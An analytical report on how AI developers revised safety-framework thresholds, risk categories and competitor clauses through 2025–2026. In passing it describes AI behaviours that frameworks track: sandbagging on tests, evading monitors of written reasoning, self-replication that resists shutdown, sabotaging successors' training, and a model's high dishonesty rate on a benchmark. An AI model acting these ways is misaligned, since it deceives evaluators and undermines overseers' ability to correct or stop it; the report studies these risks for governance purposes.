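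Thresholds were vague before the laws applied. In late 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on how they identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would accept or specified the level of capability at which they would pause development.

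### Changes in wording since early 2025

| Date | Developer and risk | Old threshold | New threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic, AI research | Automating an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically speeding up AI progress, as one threshold | The same two abilities as separate thresholds | Clearer |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons ("High") | Helping an expert develop a novel threat, or helping someone with basic training create a threat | Helping someone with a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Higher for help to experts; clearer for help to novices |
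| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, cyberattack | Cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more | Giving enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Vaguer |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, AI research | Being able to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to double the pace | Having substantially sped up AI progress | Vaguer, and higher |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at automating an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold, at compressing two years of progress into one | Higher |
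| February 2026 | Anthropic, novel weapons | Substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme | Significantly helping, for example, an expert-backed team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Lower for the kind of attacker; higher for the damage |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, AI research | Compressing two years of progress into one | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | Clearer |
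| May 2026 | Anthropic, novel weapons | Significantly helping a team | Substituting for a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Higher for the model's ability; lower for the damage; clearer |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, AI research | Double the pace expected without AI's help | Also double the fastest sustained pace seen without AI's help | Higher |

OpenAI's 2025 revision left a gap for models that help experts design a moderately dangerous new pathogen but are little use to novices. Such a model would have reached "High" under the 2023 framework. Under the new one, it reaches neither "High" nor "Critical", the top level, which requires the new threat to be highly dangerous. However, OpenAI fixed the point of comparison at the tools people had in 2021, rather than whatever is available at the time, so the threshold doesn't rise every time a better chatbot comes out.

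Google DeepMind's new cyber threshold is harder to test than the old one. The old threshold was based on how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, which researchers can try to measure by comparing attacks with and without the model. The new one is based on how much expected harm the model adds. To estimate that, researchers also have to guess how many attackers would use the model, whom they would attack and how much damage they would do, so two careful teams could easily disagree.

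A single revision lowered Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons in one respect and raised it in another. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make and use a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since version 3.3 in May, potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough. But the model must now enable the team to do the whole job, including design, testing, formulation and spread, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred top specialists. This second change resembles the difference between the search-engine and start-to-finish wordings in the biological example.

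Anthropic also made the new wording easier to apply by specifying that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that testers compare the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A dispute about whether a model has crossed the threshold can now focus on evidence instead of the meaning of "significantly". Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely.

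### Meta's "uniquely" and xAI's test scores

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had a top threshold that a model could hardly cross. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could end in catastrophe, if the company could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what else attackers can use. A chatbot that guides a novice through every step of making a pathogen does not uniquely enable the attack if another company's chatbot can do the same. On this reading, only the first company to build a dangerous ability could cross the threshold, and its model would fall below the threshold once a rival caught up.

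The framework also had a lower threshold, which Meta called "High", for models that gave significant help towards such an attack without making it possible. Meta said it would not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk. This lower threshold partly addresses Ayobami's objection that a model could help with nearly every step of an attack without triggering safeguards, though Meta's staff still had to decide what counted as significant help.

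xAI set numerical limits instead. Under its August 2025 framework, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. These limits are clearer than most other companies' thresholds, but they measure how a model behaves and not what it is able to do. If xAI trains a very capable model to refuse the test questions, the model passes, even if a determined user can get around the refusals. The company therefore never has to add stronger safeguards just because its models have become more dangerous.

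xAI's honesty limit is also generous, which shows that a precise numerical threshold can be so easy to meet that it has no effect. Grok 4 passed despite giving dishonest answers in 43 percent of cases on the MASK benchmark, according to xAI's own results.

### What happened when models reached a threshold

The best evidence that a threshold can constrain a developer is still Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had to add a package of safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include filters, which are smaller AI models called classifiers, and Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around them. For security, Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access to the model's weights and to let only approved software run on staff computers.

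Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. The argument about which danger is larger is reasonable, but filters do nothing against an insider who steals the weights, and the timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could achieve.

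Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its policy allows exemptions from the filters for trusted users, so this did not necessarily break the policy.

Even so, Anthropic has kept this threshold almost unchanged through every revision since, apart from limiting it to chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 weakened promises about future safeguards but did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic had already spent much of the money needed to build those, so keeping the promise was relatively cheap.

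In July 2025, two months after Anthropic, OpenAI also applied a threshold before anyone had shown that a model had crossed it. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Its framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before release. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to check conversations about biology, and said that it could ban users who sought dangerous help. In August, it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same designation.

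Google DeepMind's alerts are weaker evidence, because the company places them below its thresholds to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After the cyber alert, Google DeepMind planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. But it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, so it could release it without the full safeguards. An alert is useful if it leads a company to build safeguards early, but it doesn't require the company to have them ready.

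In the most demanding case, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026. Under its April 2025 framework, this level covered models that could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the "Critical" standard. The rating is evidence against the idea that developers place their top thresholds permanently out of reach. But OpenAI writes both the threshold and the safeguard standard, so whether the threshold constrained it depends on how hard the standard was to meet.

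### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research more than any of its other thresholds. The company worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives sooner than expected.

In March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would cross the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

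By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold. On 10 February, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold. The only remaining threshold was for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic had previously used this as its working definition of AI R&D-5.

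This is the clearest case of a developer raising a threshold that its models were about to reach. Both the change and the less demanding promises that replaced the old threshold fit the incentive argument from the previous section. But the lower threshold was also hard to apply, and version 3.0 added a threshold for models with enough access and ability to plausibly carry out serious sabotage, for example by interfering with how their successors are trained. At that threshold, Anthropic has to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports, similar to the sabotage reports it had already promised for its most capable models. The main loss is that Anthropic no longer has to explain how it brought the risk down to an acceptable level, which is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

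#### What "two years in one" means

Readers disagreed about whether version 3.0 referred to AI doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace at which AI as a whole improves. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of improvement. This is a much higher bar, as an example in the policy shows.

Suppose that in a normal year, the computing power used to train models triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain in "effective" computing power. Doubling that pace means making two years' gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress in algorithms (3 × 3 × 3).

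Researchers would have to become more productive still, because they need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which computing power and ideas matter about equally, so researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Her assumed speed-up of two to three times implies that researchers get four to nine times as much done. She thinks the figure today may be nearer ten, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If Anthropic had meant doubled productivity, its models would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier.

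Version 3.1 also added a second way to cross the threshold, which applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The old lower threshold required only that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic now counts the doubling as soon as it "observe[s] or expect[s]" it, which can be before progress has sped up. Google DeepMind made the opposite change in 2025 and stopped counting models that merely could speed up progress.

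Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change this threshold, but version 3.4 raised it in July 2026. Until then, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It now also compares the pace of progress with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Suppose AI used to improve by 10 points a year, but new ideas have become so scarce that without AI's help it would now improve by only 5. AI tools keep it at 10. Because that is double the 5 points expected without them, Anthropic could have counted the threshold as crossed under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 20 points, double the earlier rate. Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend seem "likely" to lead to even faster acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it "could".

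Anthropic said it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress might stay steady. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's argument makes sense for that purpose, but a company that got half its speed of progress from AI would already have handed much of its research over to AI. The new threshold might miss a shift that the old, lower one might have caught.

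OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "Critical" threshold for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign of reaching it was developing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024, for several months. Anthropic's doubling is much easier to reach. But OpenAI also had a lower threshold, "High", at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Anthropic no longer has a lower threshold of this kind for AI research.

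#### Crossing the threshold

Even after the July change, Anthropic took only four months to reach the threshold. In its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said publicly that AI-driven acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unredacted version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

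METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the Risk Report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

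Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. But a numerical threshold is of little use for holding a company to account if the company keeps most of the relevant figures secret. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

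Anthropic changed its position in November, in filings for its public share offering. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covered only that model.

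If Anthropic had kept a threshold based only on observed progress, without the phrase "or expect", it might not have declared the threshold crossed until much later. In the same filings, it admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to less than it might seem. The company plans to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
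- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- test systematically whether its models behave as intended, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own filters than the participants in its public reward programmes are collectively;
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

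Anthropic had started some of this work before it crossed the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, and it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had completed the goal on testing its filters on 6 October. These plans may well have pushed the company to do useful work early, which is one purpose of a threshold, but they also mean that crossing the threshold changes less. The roadmap containing the detailed goals is also easy to revise, and Anthropic describes them as public goals, not "hard commitments". In one update, Anthropic wrote that it had become sceptical that isolated computer networks were feasible within one to two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work.

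The outside review is the firmest new requirement. If a report covers models past this threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer then publishes an assessment, including whether the public redactions were reasonable. The assessment could embarrass the company but can't stop a release.

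Stronger security would probably cost more. The next security standard in the earlier policy, which was meant to stop even states from stealing the weights, is now only a recommendation Anthropic makes for the industry. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay is evidence that Anthropic will make real sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't show that a threshold forced Anthropic to do so.

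Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research twice in 2026 and still met it. It is much less certain that meeting the threshold constrains the company, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause or to withhold a model simply for crossing it. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

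## Have developers dropped risk categories?

OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped risk categories from their voluntary frameworks since early 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion and downgraded nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic left out nuclear and radiological weapons and stopped mentioning cyberattacks. All of these risks appear in the companies' compliance frameworks, although OpenAI sets no real thresholds for some of them. Developers also added categories over the same period, mostly for models that deceive or sabotage.

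### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had thresholds for persuasion. At the top level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024, so a model one level higher would have needed safeguards before release.

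In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. None of these has a capability threshold, so OpenAI no longer has to add safeguards when its models become more persuasive.

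OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that meet all five:

- plausible, so that OpenAI can identify how frontier AI would lead to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for harm;
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
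- net new, so that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Persuasion fits the last criterion badly. A campaign to sway an election takes weeks, during which journalists and rival campaigns can respond. It would also be hard to show that such a campaign had killed thousands of people. Measuring persuasion is less of an obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI-generated content could influence people as effectively as human-written content.

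The criteria are reasonable for a framework about sudden disasters, but OpenAI chose them, and different criteria would have kept persuasion in the framework. OpenAI says in a footnote that the criteria were partly informed by Meta's framework, published two months earlier, which fits the explanation that companies copy one another. Fear of a fine is a poor explanation, because neither SB 53 nor the European duties applied yet.

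Fortune reported that safety experts were divided over the revision. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks and warned that OpenAI's change log was incomplete.

Nuclear and radiological weapons were among the risks OpenAI downgraded. They had shared a category with biological and chemical weapons, but the company made them a "Research Category", which has no thresholds. For such categories, it promises to study how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

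OpenAI also split up its old category of model autonomy. It kept thresholds for AI self-improvement but made autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown, a research category. It argued that it did not yet understand well enough how such replication could cause severe harm. Anthropic had similarly turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

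OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance framework it published in May 2026, brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. However, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it. The company's voluntary framework still leaves persuasion out.

### Anthropic and nuclear, radiological and cyber risks

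In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its policy as having thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not restored those thresholds by version 3.4 in July.

Anthropic's policy never had a formal threshold for cyberattacks. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 version as saying that cyber operations "require significant investigation", and Williams and Freund note that these operations were under "active assessment". Version 3.0 removed these references. Anthropic therefore gave up a public plan to investigate cyber risks, which is a smaller loss than giving up a threshold would have been.

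Williams and Freund found no explanation for either change in the new policy. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is plausible for radiological weapons, because the policy defines catastrophic risk with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" in mind. A radioactive device that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall far below that level. Anthropic also says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most and will use separate documents for any legal requirements that go further.

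This explanation works less well for cyberattacks. In its June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) named offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that all frontier developers should have to test for. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) also blocks some risky security work unless users apply for access as professionals. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

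Anthropic limited access to a strong model, a costly safeguard, although its voluntary policy had no cyber threshold. A missing category therefore doesn't show that a company ignores the risk. But because the policy lacks this threshold, Anthropic could loosen the restrictions without revising it.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more risks than its voluntary policy. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it said that it covered cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its voluntary policy without explaining why. The praise is more accurate for the compliance framework, because Anthropic would have to publish a justification for making a similar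 change there.

### Categories that developers added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also added the threshold for high-stakes sabotage. By July, Anthropic had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned model is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly to models used inside AI companies at first, and perhaps later to models used by governments.

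OpenAI's 2025 revision created research categories for similar dangers, including undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A research category can matter even without its own threshold. If a model sandbags, OpenAI may use a cautiously high estimate of its capabilities, which could put the model over a threshold elsewhere in the framework.

Another of these categories, long-range autonomy, covers models that can carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI mentions it when explaining why models with strong cyber abilities need safeguards against misalignment, but it doesn't set a measurable level of autonomy. That leaves room for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

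In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind added one. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds, so it is as hard to test as the company's revised cyber threshold. Google DeepMind also expanded its provisions on misaligned models that might stop people from directing them or shutting them down.

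### Do categories survive only where the law names them?

One explanation for these changes is that companies keep only the risk categories that the law names. The table compares the two American companies that have published both kinds of framework. "Yes" for Anthropic's compliance framework means the company lists the risk as covered.

| Risk | Named in California's definition? | Named in the EU Code's list? | OpenAI, voluntary (April 2025) | OpenAI, compliance (May 2026) | Anthropic, voluntary (July 2026) | Anthropic, compliance (July 2026) |
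|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Thresholds | Tiers | Thresholds | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Research category | Named, but no specific tiers | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Thresholds | Tiers | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | Named, but no tiers | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Mostly research categories | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold for sabotage | Yes |
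| Automated AI research | No | No | Thresholds | Mentioned under loss of control | Threshold | Not listed separately |

The explanation fits the compliance frameworks well, since they cover every risk that either law names, but it fits the voluntary ones poorly. California's definition includes nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyberattacks, but Anthropic left all three out of its voluntary policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Neither law names automated AI research as a separate category, yet both companies have thresholds for it in their voluntary frameworks. The companies seem to choose the categories in these frameworks by what worries them most.

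OpenAI's wording also suggests that it consulted the laws when writing its compliance categories. It defines loss of control partly as being unable to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", as the EU Code does, and adds the crimes listed in California's definition, such as murder and extortion.

California's definition specifies the size of the harm and the ways a model can contribute to it. A developer has to consider weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it can argue that its models don't pose a material risk of that size in one of these areas. The European list leaves less room for that argument because signatories must always treat its four risks as systemic, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains.

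Manipulation is the best test of the difference between the two laws' risk lists, because only the European list includes it. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement, which was mainly about California's SB 53, did not mention manipulation. By 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission could start enforcing the European duties, Anthropic was listing it among the risks its compliance framework covered. This fits the idea that developers add a risk to their frameworks when a law names it, although the framework may already have covered manipulation in December without the announcement mentioning it. OpenAI wrote one document for both laws, and it probably covers manipulation because of the European list, since California's law doesn't require developers to address that risk.

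The European list may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added its manipulation threshold two months after the Commission published the Code. But OpenAI has not put persuasion back into its voluntary framework, so the list has not made every developer treat manipulation as a priority.

### Categories without thresholds

The Code requires measurable tiers for each of its four risks, but OpenAI's document has only a short paragraph on manipulation, with no tiers. OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be for the other three risks, but says it is still in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. For European purposes the document is a public summary, so the version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more. But OpenAI is unlikely to have a finished set of tiers for manipulation if it is still working out how to assess it.

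Without tiers, no model can cross a threshold for manipulation, however persuasive it becomes. OpenAI does promise not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and this promise covers manipulation. But OpenAI can hardly judge that risk unacceptable if it has no method for estimating it.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than tests before release. This is a good argument in the case of influence operations. A persuasive essay about a tax is harmless when a student writes it for a debate, but may be part of an influence operation when a foreign agency posts a thousand versions from fake accounts. Tests before release can't tell these uses apart, but investigators who see the accounts and their activity sometimes can.

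Monitoring can only find a campaign that has already begun, and it misses people who run a stolen copy of the model on their own machines. Tests before release could also help OpenAI decide how much monitoring a new model needs. The company uses both testing and monitoring to address the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it can monitor without giving up testing.

The novelty of the subject doesn't fully explain the missing tiers either. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but it still wrote three. The middle one covers models that can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor their written reasoning. OpenAI could have published similarly rough tiers for manipulation, perhaps starting with the levels in its 2023 framework. Instead, beyond naming manipulation as a risk, it has added little to the monitoring it had already promised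 when it removed persuasion.

OpenAI's compliance framework has a similar gap for nuclear and radiological weapons. It names them, but its two higher tiers for weapons mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI argues that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk without access to secrets. These are good reasons not to publish a detailed nuclear test, but they are weaker for radiological weapons, because a "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs no fissile material. OpenAI says it will keep researching both risks with national security experts.

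The automated research threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy covers any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, with AI, energy, robotics and weapons development given as examples. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, where it thinks models are strongest and progress is easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could soon lead to the other dangers. These priorities are sensible, but Anthropic could miss a model that transformed weapons development without speeding up AI research.

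## Have developers made safeguards depend on what competitors do?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Google allow themselves weaker safeguards if rivals' safeguards are weak. Anthropic once had a similar clause. Since February 2026 it has instead made weaker promises about its future models, and promised to do more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. No developer appears to have used a competitor clause, and OpenAI left its clause out of its compliance framework.

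### Marginal risk

Competitor clauses rest on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond some baseline. Suppose a rival's chatbot already guides novices through making a pathogen. A second chatbot that does the same is just as dangerous in absolute terms, but its marginal risk may be low because people who want such help can already get it.

OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, and that baseline is fixed. If a developer instead uses a competitor's latest model as the baseline, its own model can start to look safer just because the competitor has released something dangerous.

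Few other industries reason this way. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones, but require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model adds something to existing tools, but according to GovAI, even the Forum has warned that developers' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

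### Clauses that let safeguards fall

The competitor clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that risk, but only if it:

- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
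- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, so the minimum it sets depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's block 20 percent. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 21 percent and still be more protective, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

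Fortune reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it, but a less noticeable provision in the same framework may matter as much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold, including any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how this affected the decision or keep its safeguards stronger than its competitors'. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a competitor was careless, without OpenAI ever invoking the formal clause.

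Google's comparison has fewer conditions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. According to GovAI, Google removed that line in September but still allowed itself to adjust security to match similar public models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, also applies the comparison to misuse safeguards. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider how capable and how well protected other public models are. For example, if similar models have few safeguards, the risk its own model adds is probably low. Google may also accept weight security below its recommended level if it matches other developers' security for similar models.

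Google does not promise to rigorously confirm what its rivals are doing, tell the public, or stay ahead of them. But it does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for releasing models that could automate AI research or act against their developers' wishes. This makes sense, because Google's model is not easier to control when another company has a model it can't control.

Meta's first framework used the word "uniquely" to include a comparison with rivals in its top threshold, so it needed no separate clause about them. GovAI adds that Meta also weighed the benefits of releasing models below that threshold, which might lead it to release them with fewer safeguards. Other companies could then cite those models as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

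### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor, like a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic said it could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and that it would make the case publicly as far as possible.

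In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a broader footnote, under which the competitor no longer had to resemble a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that it would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in urging the US government to act. The earlier version had provided for consulting governments about the decision itself. Unlike OpenAI's later clause, the footnote didn't limit how far the safeguards could be lowered.

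The first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund point out that the footnote made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic did not correct readers who thought otherwise.

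Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause commitment. It also separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The measures Anthropic moved into the second group include security that would protect a model's weights from theft by states, which is about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic recommends this level for its most dangerous thresholds but says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

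An appendix describes when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to do more:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a model past its AI research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
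- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

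Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if other developers did not have them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add to them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The table shows how this applies to a model past the AI research threshold when stronger safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Under the 2024 footnote | Since February 2026 |
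|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Wait for the required safeguards | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Wait for the required safeguards | Delay until its protection matches theirs |
| One close competitor has weak safeguards | Wait, or decide to lower the requirement and say so | No duty to delay |
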